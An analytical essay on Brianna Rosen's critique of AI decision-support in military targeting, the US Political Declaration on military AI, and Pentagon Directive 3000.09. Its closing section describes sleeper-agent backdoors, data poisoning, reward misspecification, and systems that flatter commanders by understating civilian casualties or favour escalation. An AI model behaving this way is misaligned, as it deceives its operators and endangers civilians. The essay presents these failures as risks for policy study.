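# Brianna Rosen on the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

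## Brianna Rosen and her argument about AI targeting

Brianna Rosen is a researcher on technology and war who spent about a decade in the US government before moving to the University of Oxford. She writes about drones, military artificial intelligence and who is accountable for mistaken killings. Her work bears on two sets of American rules: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy ("the Declaration"), which states endorse voluntarily, and Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 ("the Directive"), the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Her view of such rules is based on an argument about how armies already use AI to choose targets, which she developed mainly from the war in Gaza.

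Rosen worked at the White House National Security Council and in the Office of the Vice President, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where she now directs the Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy. In a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), she said that she was at the National Security Council under President Obama and that her interest in military AI grew out of work on the US drone programme. Just Security, a law and policy forum based at New York University, lists her as an executive editor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, names her on an undated page as its research director for frontier security.

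### Two kinds of system

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to people, who make the formal decision. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Suppose an army is looking for enemy vehicles hidden near a town. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems* (April 2026), describe how a decision-support system might handle such a case. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts from nearby civilians to give analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options using only what is already in the area, and the software suggests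 a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new casualty estimate. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. By contrast, an autonomous weapon sent after the same vehicles might be a drone that circles the area, matches a shape to a stored profile and attacks without anyone approving that particular strike.

Only the decision-support system keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that by then the software has already filtered what the commander sees. They write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

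### The lesson from drones

Rosen came to this worry through drones. Officials in the Obama administration promoted drone strikes as "legal, ethical, and wise", reasoning that precise weapons would spare lives. Critics mostly debated whether it was ethical to kill from a distance without risking one's own forces. In the Carnegie Council interview, Rosen said that this debate had obscured the real problem. Drones made force easier to use, so the United States used it in more places and for longer. The missiles were precise, but people aimed them using intelligence that was sometimes wrong or out of date. Her example is the US strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

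Rosen said the slow review by many agencies that preceded American drone strikes let through "countless" mistakes, but that going without it would be "a complete disaster". The comparison supports the limited point that hitting a target accurately does not correct an error in choosing it. The drone record cannot show how much AI adds to such errors or reduces them.

Rosen's earliest article in Just Security's archive of writing on AI, *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, dates from 3 October 2023, four days before the Hamas attack on Israel. It still dealt largely with autonomous weapons, and began with Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of them within two years. But Rosen also predicted that "the largest shift will be the least visible", as algorithms sifted intelligence and drone footage to compile target lists for people to approve.

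She argued that human oversight and compliance with existing law are "essential, but not sufficient", and that policy guidance cannot replace law. She pointed to the White House's then-new memorandum on drone strikes and special operations raids, which has no binding legal force and contains numerous exemptions for self-defence, and which the government can suspend in secret. She did not mention the Declaration, launched that February, by name. Her objection also applies to it, because it is a voluntary norm, a standard that a state accepts publicly without a legal duty to keep it.

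She made four recommendations. The United States should have one policy on AI in drone warfare for the whole government, since Pentagon directives do not necessarily bind the intelligence agencies that help to find targets. Every drone operation should require two authorised people, a rule borrowed from the handling of nuclear weapons. Agencies should audit their AI systems regularly, brief Congress on the results and publish a redacted version. Only seconds or minutes should pass between a person's approval and the strike, so that no drone works through an old kill list by itself. This last recommendation is in slight tension with her plea, two months later, to slow the killing down, but the two are compatible if officials take their time over the review and the strike promptly follows their approval.

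### Gaza: the figures

Rosen published *Unhuman Killings* in Just Security on 15 December 2023, when the Palestinian death toll had passed 18,000. She cited a calculation by Yagil Levy, an Israeli professor, that civilians made up more than 60 per cent of the dead, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per cent in Israeli campaigns from 2012 onwards. Israeli officials had promoted AI as a way to make targeting more precise, but Rosen proposed that it might partly explain the higher share of civilian deaths.

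Her most striking figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until January 2023. In a Ynetnews interview that summer, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities*, he said Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During its 2021 operation there, a new "machine" produced 100 a day, and the IDF attacked half of them. Taken literally, his figures mean that target production rose 730-fold.

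Kochavi's "machine" was the Targeting Directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers using AI, so his comparison does not isolate the software's effect. Other accounts give much smaller gains. According to JNS, Kochavi himself told a military intelligence conference that the army now identified in "a month or two" what had once taken a year. The Jerusalem Post put the improvement at tenfold, from 10 targets in ten days to 100. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, Brumfiel's (2023) report for the American broadcaster NPR, includes an estimate of at least fiftyfold from Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had advised the Israeli government on targeting. All the accounts report gains, but the sizes differ by a factor of about a hundred.

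Rosen reported that Israel had attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months of the war that began in October 2023, "more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza". Her comparison uses totals from wars of different lengths. Brumfiel, using the Israeli military's own numbers, counted more than 22,000 targets struck by 14 December, against 1,500 in the whole 2021 conflict, and calculated that the daily rate had a little more than doubled. He also found that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets in 2021 had come from Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), the AI system at the centre of Rosen's article. Nobody outside the IDF knows how many of the later 22,000 did.

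### From faster lists to perfunctory approval

Rosen reasons from these numbers in four steps. The first is that AI speeds up the production of targets. She could rely on the IDF for this, since it had announced that Gospel helped it "produce targets at a fast pace" and that it had completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days.

The next step in her argument is that the pool of targets widens. In earlier wars, Israel would run out of known combatants and military sites to hit. With that constraint gone, she argued, it became practical to attack junior operatives whose deaths bring little military advantage and whom the army would normally have left alone. This matters because a faster campaign against the same kinds of target would kill more people but would not by itself raise the civilian share of the dead. Attacking minor figures while accepting as many bystander deaths per strike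 as before, or more, would raise that share, as would identifying targets less accurately.

The third step is that people have less time to check each entry as the list grows and the tempo rises. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires them to check, because they must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Some errors may also be built into the recommendations. Analysts had not kept records of the candidates they had examined and rejected, so the system tested in 2021 had many examples of targets but none of non-targets. It is not known whether the army has since fixed this.

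In the last step, approval becomes perfunctory. Rosen based this on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, which she expected to be worst in a crisis. In support, she quoted a remark that reviews under such acceleration become "more and more constrained". She credited it to Mimran, but the speaker in Brumfiel's report is Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology. The error does not undermine Rosen's argument, because Mimran made the closely related point that analysts under pressure will be tempted to "flow with the machine".

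Israel's own statements establish the first step of Rosen's argument and lend some support to the second, but for the third and fourth she wrote in December 2023 of what was "likely". In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published more direct testimony from unnamed military sources about a second system, Lavender. They said it scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood that they were militants, picked out more than 30,000 people, and was wrong about a tenth of the time. They also said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, long enough to confirm that the target was male. Interviewed in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, Rosen said that automation bias was a risk whether or not the 20-second claim was true. She added that the true error rate could be well above 10 per cent if the army's idea of a militant's habits was too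 broad. For instance, the army might treat moving house often as suspicious, even though almost everyone in Gaza had fled their homes.

### The Israeli reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this picture. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. In a longer statement of June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF said it was "completely false" that either tool selects targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law. According to the statement, Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to review. The analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then separately assesses the expected civilian harm before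 deciding whether to strike. The IDF also says the tools make errors less likely. It said in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald that they have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

Much of this reply is compatible with Rosen's argument. She objects to a process in which people approve every target, so her argument does not depend on the software choosing targets by itself. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tried to reconcile the rival accounts, noted that the IDF does not appear to deny that digital tools help it produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is over the quality of the review. The IDF has described its procedures, but its statement does not include the figures Rosen asked for in December 2023: how many minutes people spend on each target, what share they reject, and how often the systems are wrong.

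Independent analysts have had to work around the same gap. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Sylvia (2025) acknowledged that outsiders cannot determine exactly what the systems do because the IDF has not given them access. He still judged it clear that Israel was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting without making it more refined.

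### How much of the harm is AI's?

Rosen named several causes of the deaths besides AI. Hamas operates among civilians and beneath their homes. Israeli officials, speaking anonymously, had acknowledged hitting targets they once would not have thought worth the risk to bystanders. US intelligence assessed that nearly half the munitions dropped on Gaza were unguided. She offered AI as a further explanation, and in March 2024 she told the Carnegie Council that "we do not know the full extent" to which it accounted for the deaths.

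David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that he would blame any failures on people who "have the wrong rules" and not on faulty machines. Rosen's argument does not refute this point, since an army that accepts more civilian deaths per strike will cause more of them with or without software. But permissive rules do far more damage when analysts find thousands of targets a year than when they find 50. Sylvia observes that even an accurate system can serve an effectively indiscriminate campaign if commanders set the threshold for identifying a target low enough.

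In the same interview as her concession, Rosen says she can imagine no counterfactual in which AI saved lives in Gaza. Her evidence does not support so strong a claim. A slower army without AI might have bombed less, or it might have bombed with poorer information. Determining which is more likely would require strike records that Israel has not released. Her more general view is easier to defend. She argues that AI could in principle reduce civilian harm if commanders used the time it saves for tactical pauses and closer checks, but that they probably will not.

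### Humans "in the loop"

In December 2023, Rosen concluded that the "doomsday scenario of killer algorithms" had already arrived in Gaza, with humans fully "in the loop". Two days before the war began, the UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Rosen pointed out that such a treaty would probably not apply to Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon. By March 2024, she was saying that the whole debate had focused on "the wrong question".

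That is a little unfair to the campaigners for a ban. Anthony King, a professor of defence and security studies at the University of Exeter, told Brumfiel that he sees targeting algorithms as an intermediate step towards weapons that need little or no human intervention. If he is right, early rules on such weapons are not a distraction. Diplomats have also begun to catch up. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in June 2025 that decision-support systems were drawing growing attention, and compared their risks and legal treatment with those of autonomous weapons.

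The use of AI in targeting has spread faster than the rules governing it. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) listed Gaza, Ukraine and Iran as wars in which AI below the threshold of lethal autonomy already contributes to the use of force. She and Anderson-Samways call for careful human review of every AI-generated target and a named person accountable for each engagement. Rosen argues that human approval is not a safeguard by itself, because its value depends on how much time the person has and what they can check besides the system's own output. A debate limited to autonomous weapons misses these questions, because a human always gives approval in the systems already used in war.

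## The Political Declaration and the states that endorsed it

The Declaration is a two-page list of good practices for armed forces that develop and use AI. The US State Department launched it in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, and replaced it that November with a revised version that other states endorsed. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration does not change or add to the legal obligations of endorsing states. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration. He and Jenks, a US Army adviser on the law of war, wrote their commentary to promote it.

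### What endorsing states undertake

The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines AI as the ability of machines to do things that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as "generating recommendations". The measures apply to all "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks take to cover weapons, decision-support systems, software that fuses intelligence data, and even payroll and promotion software. A program such as Gospel is therefore the kind of system the Declaration covers, although Israel has not endorsed it.

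Under one of the Declaration's ten measures, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. A legal review is a state's check that a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct one. Reviews are only an example of the steps states could take under the Declaration. Steene and Jenks write that training in the law of war, or a channel for reporting violations, could also count.

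Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks note that this measure does not cover use, which they place under the measures on law, care and training. A general might have to approve a targeting program before analysts receive it, but this measure would not require him to review it again once they are working through its lists in wartime. Steene and Jenks cite, as an example of senior oversight, the reviews of autonomous weapons under the Directive, the Declaration's domestic counterpart.

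The measure on training is the most relevant to the problems Rosen describes in Gaza. Under it, people who use military AI, or approve its use, should understand its limits well enough to judge its output in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". But an army could train its analysts thoroughly and still give them only 20 seconds to review each name. The Declaration sets no minimum review time and does not require a person to approve each strike. Its preamble refers only to "a responsible human chain of command and control".

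States should also "minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks defend the word "unintended" with the example of an army that deliberately sets its promotion software to favour air defence officers. States should test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor any that keep learning in service to make sure that their safety features have not degraded. States should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior", though this safeguard is for malfunctions and would do little where the software works as the army intends, as in Rosen's account of Gaza.

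Outsiders would have trouble checking whether states follow the declaration. Under the declaration, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its systems, but Steene and Jenks stress that this measure gives no one else that access. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but the declaration sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

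### From one endorser to 54

The February version had twelve practices. It still had no announced endorsers in late October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. The State Department then cut the list to ten. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletions. The most important deletion was a practice under which states would keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described it as a cardinal proposal of the February text. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, had expected states to accept it easily, since none had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches. Depp worked at the Center for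 a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. After the deletion, CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) urged the United States to seek agreement on the nuclear norms again.

The wording on law also became weaker. Under the February text, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states were to take "effective steps" to ensure that military AI "will only be used" lawfully. The November text replaced "effective" with "appropriate" and omitted "only."

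Other edits widened the Declaration. The preamble to the February version, the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), mentioned only the law of armed conflict. The November preamble adds that every military use of AI must comply with applicable international law. The definition of AI also changed. Its list of examples had ended with "taking action" and now ends with "generating recommendations", which is what a decision-support system does.

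Other states joined quickly once the new text was ready. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 had endorsed it. Later that month Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* counted 45 besides the United States, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Vergun (2023) gave a total of 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news report of 22 November. By January the figure was 51. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) quotes Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, as pleased that "it's not just the usual suspects".

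The State Department held the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), put the number of endorsers at 54. Participants came from 60 countries, so at least six governments took part without having endorsed the declaration. The endorsing states also planned three working groups, with five countries sharing the chairs: the United States, Canada, Austria, Portugal and Bahrain. Rosen later gave less exact figures for the number of endorsers, writing "more than 50" in August and "over 50" in December.

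### Rosen's verdict in 2024

Rosen (2024) wrote in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* on 6 August 2024 that the Declaration was "an important step" towards international norms, and argued that states should "expand the scope and ambition" of the Declaration. She supported non-binding policy and proposed a remedy for each of her criticisms.

Rosen's most damaging complaint was that China, Russia and Israel had not endorsed the Declaration. Russia's and Israel's armies were fighting in Ukraine and Gaza, which she said had become "testing grounds for military AI". She went too far in writing that the Declaration's principles apply "primarily to Western countries". More than half the endorsers were European, but CNAS pointed out that others, including Libya, came from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

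Rosen recommended confidence-building measures with China and the Global South that start from a common interest in stability and leave values aside at first. She also recommended putting pressure on allies. In the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), she urged American diplomats to sign up more countries, "particularly allies who may be among the worst abusers of this technology". She named Israel the same month on a Just Security podcast, *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), and said that the United States has leverage over it.

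Rosen did not say what form the pressure should take. An Israeli endorsement would not necessarily have changed any targeting, since the IDF already defends its procedures as lawful. But it would have given other governments public promises to hold Israel to, including one to release information.

Rosen found another gap in the phrase "military organizations". Under the first measure, states should have these organizations adopt the principles. She took this to imply that a civilian agency such as the CIA or Mossad could use AI to identify targets for military action without having to follow the principles. She proposed extending the Declaration to every defence-related use of AI, inside or outside the military chain of command.

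The text supports her reading but does not settle it. A government could cite the first measure to exempt its intelligence agencies, but it could also choose to include them, because most of the other measures concern "military AI capabilities" with no mention of who operates them. The gap made little difference in Gaza, where Gospel and Lavender are army systems, but it is more serious for American drone strikes, which depend partly on civilian intelligence agencies.

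Rosen accepted that existing law applies to AI but complained that states had not worked out how it applies to particular uses. A decision-support system is not a weapon, so Article 36 would not necessarily require a legal review of it. She wanted the stricter standards of human rights law to govern uses outside armed conflict, but the Declaration does not mention human rights law by name. She recommended that governments develop shared interpretations case by case, as lawyers had done for cyber operations in the Oxford Process. She also wanted governments to show allies redacted versions of their legal reviews, including reviews of decision-support systems, because differences over the law had at times impeded joint American and European counterterrorism operations. The obstacle, as she wrote in August, is that states are unwilling to be transparent about sensitive military and intelligence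 tools.

Rosen's last complaint was that poorer states lack the means to comply, because testing a system throughout its life takes engineers and money. She called capacity building "the missing part of the conversation" and wanted states to share technical tools and expertise as well as advice. She said the United States and Britain had a particular responsibility to do so.

Later evidence supports her concern about law and capacity. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that 31 member states replied when the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier drew 73 replies. Bruun and colleagues infer that states are better equipped to discuss autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them.

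### The Seoul summit

The REAIM summits are separate from the Declaration, although the two began at the same meeting. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits to bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. In The Hague in 2023, 57 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a short Call to Action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a longer Blueprint for Action. Rosen reported that roughly 30 of the governments present did not. China was one of them. Russia did not endorse it either, and Israel had endorsed neither REAIM document.

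The Blueprint covered all military applications of AI, including intelligence operations and decision-making, as Rosen had wanted. But she called its principles "quite banal", including the statements that humans remain accountable for AI and that international law applies to it. Because so many governments declined to endorse even these, she concluded that governments disagree about what "responsible" AI means, and that democracies take a more "values-driven approach" to preventing harm than authoritarian governments do. She warned against taking this to mean that authoritarian governments are indifferent. In one session, Chinese representatives had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

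Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026, gives a more specific explanation for China's refusal, which is that Beijing objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. A split between democracies and authoritarian states also fits the earlier record poorly, because Brazil, India and South Africa had not endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. Rosen was writing within days of the summit and may have generalised too soon.

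If the State Department removed the nuclear language from the Declaration to attract endorsers, it may not have needed to, since the Blueprint contained similar language and drew more states than the Declaration had by March 2024.

### Inadequate, or usefully broad?

Long before Rosen assessed the Declaration, on the day of its launch, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the principles but objected that nobody could readily enforce them. Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the association, said a state could endorse them, claim to comply and then "violate them with impunity". The association wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to keep humans in control of lethal force. An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was harsher, calling the Declaration an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty.

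Depp defended it against these critics and against Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer who feared that it would restrict commanders for no legal reason. He replied to Dunlap that a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is useless, so militaries would give up little by following the practices. His answer to the campaigners was that treaty talks had stalled, and that widely accepted norms could later become the blueprint for a treaty. He thought the broad wording was a strength because many countries could easily agree to it.

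Rosen shared Depp's view that non-binding norms were worth having and that a treaty was unlikely. She was closer to the Arms Control Association in thinking that general principles leave civilians poorly protected, though she proposed more detailed guidance where the Association wanted binding law. The evidence supports Depp on attracting endorsers, since more than 50 states joined within five months of the revision. It does not answer Klare, because the number of endorsements doesn't show how states behave. Depp also warned that without significant American effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine".

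### After January 2025

Rosen considered that danger in *The AI Presidency*, which Just Security published in December 2024, after Donald Trump's re-election. She wrote that the Biden administration's international efforts faced "an uncertain future" and warned that "America First" on AI could become "America Alone". But she also wrote that change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Federal agencies had built up procedures that a new president could not easily dismantle, and some of the main policies dated from Trump's first term, including the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's measure on bias to one of those principles.

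The Declaration fared worse than she had expected. The February 2026 article in Just Security reports that the Declaration's process, including its working groups, stopped when the administration changed in 2025. That December the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, though it had supported the previous one. The new resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against it. American diplomats had argued that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that allowed "any lawful use" of AI and set no other limit on its use.

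The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's document, Pathways to Action. Others signed later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not on the list. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, notes that this was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported.

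Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That is a problem for Rosen's programme, which depends on states moving from principles to specific policies. Pathways to Action avoids one sensitive matter by making no commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the major powers still did not endorse it.

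American policy at home changed less. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. It does not mention the Declaration. It requires agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test their systems, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. These rules cover the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, so in this respect the memorandum is broader than the Declaration and closer to what Rosen had asked for. But it contains no plan to promote such standards abroad. Its main instruction to the State Department is to develop a strategy for sharing with allies intelligence on threatening foreign AI.

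Horowitz, who had left government, saw "more continuity than change" in the memorandum but questioned whether people would trust this White House to carry it out. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, recalled that the Biden administration had pressed for shared international norms. Their commentary, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, suggests that Rosen's forecast was about half right. The domestic procedures lasted as well as she had expected, but the diplomacy depended on an administration that wanted it.

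In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn propose that middle powers use the REAIM summits to take over the capacity building "previously done" under the Declaration. Their phrase implies that, before it stopped, the State Department's process had begun to address the shortage of help for poorer states. But the REAIM summit in Spain ended without an announcement of another.

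## Directive 3000.09 and the systems it leaves out

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, a few weeks before the State Department launched the Declaration. American commanders and defence officials must follow the Directive, but it applies only inside the department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in American drone warfare.

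### What the Directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or a person selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and is also "operator-supervised" if a person watches it and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A homing missile fired at a chosen ship is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain type is autonomous.

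Most of the rules apply to every class. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and retest them after changes. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources. Lawyers must review each weapon the department plans to buy or modify.

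Autonomous weapons also need senior approval, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or a base.

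The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the rules on testing and legal review elsewhere in the Directive. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days in an unclassified notice that gives the reasons and expected duration, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act.

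### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Under the Directive, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take this to mean that a person must approve every strike. Even a Defense Department official said in June 2026, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

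The official was wrong. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the 2023 text, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted its absence from the 2012 version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a person has to judge the conditions and choose to use the weapon, but the weapon may then act on its own. The primer adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

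Nobody has defined "appropriate" either. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clarify the term. The vagueness is deliberate, as Noah Tan notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot deliberate as long as officers planning to bomb a building. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote for CNAS (2023) that changing the phrase would have been "very significant", because American diplomacy on autonomous weapons had relied on it.

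Because the standard is flexible, an outsider can hardly ever show that a commander has fallen short of it. Israeli sources said analysts using Lavender spent 20 seconds on a name, and even an analyst working that quickly has had an opportunity to exercise judgment. Applying the same words to decision-support systems would not by itself improve that review.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 revision was modest. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly through the addition of ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to help them through the senior review. Some department leaders had read the earlier version as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all, according to Lawfare, and the new text was meant to correct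 that reading.

A larger change may be coming. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy implied that it would reassess earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump's memorandum on AI and national security gave the department 90 days to update the Directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the department must then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest available to outsiders. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not.

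Rosen criticised the Directive in March, three months before the President's order. She wrote that it "exists as internal policy rather than statute", and that the process for updating it is "not designed to keep pace" with the technology. The Directive's history supports her point about speed. The 2012 version stayed in force for ten years, with one amendment in 2017, and the department replaced it only when its term ran out. No new text has been made public yet, despite a presidential deadline.

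Her two complaints are in tension, however. A faster process would help officials keep up with new systems, but it would also let an administration loosen the rules quickly. Fearing this outcome, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment. Congress could resolve the tension by putting the basic protections into law and leaving technical detail to the department. So far it has mostly required the department to provide information. Besides the notices and briefings, it requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

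### How software shapes the decision

Rosen's other criticism is about scope. In March she wrote that neither policy nor law had dealt adequately with the harm that decision-support systems may do to civilians. She and Bill Anderson-Samways developed the point in their spring 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, written after the US military had begun using such systems in the war with Iran.

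Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the assumption that software preserves human judgment as long as it only advises. Before a commander sees a recommendation, the software has selected the signals that matter, combined them into a judgment about a target, ranked that target against others and generated ways to attack it. The commander can refuse any option on the screen, but would find it much harder to notice a missing option or an inflated confidence score, because that would mean going back to the raw intelligence, and there may not be time.

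Generals have always chosen among options that subordinates prepared from evidence the generals never saw, but a general can question an analyst and learn over months whose judgment to discount. Software can merge several analytical steps into one recommendation and produce far more recommendations than anyone can trace back. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that go all the way from raw data to a proposed strike. It is weaker for a program that marks objects in drone footage for an analyst who then looks at the same footage. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, cites the Pentagon's Project Maven as a case in which this simpler kind of software improved accuracy and reduced analysts' errors.

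In a SIPRI paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into setting goals, choosing targets and the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission itself, but decision-support systems can influence several phases. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard provided they have the time and independent information to catch the mistake.

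### The failures and the evidence for them

An enemy could cause some of the failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. An adversary might corrupt a model's training data or feed the model false sensor readings during a battle. A saboteur might also create a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a particular trigger appears, for instance by targeting allied forces.

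A system can also go wrong without sabotage, because its objective differs from what its operators want. If developers reward the wrong thing, it may learn to prioritise minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones. A system rewarded for following existing doctrine may give bad advice when the enemy uses irregular tactics. A system may also adjust its answers to suit its users, for example by underestimating civilian casualties for a commander who is keen to strike. Or it may favour escalation, as language models did under time pressure in simulated nuclear crises.

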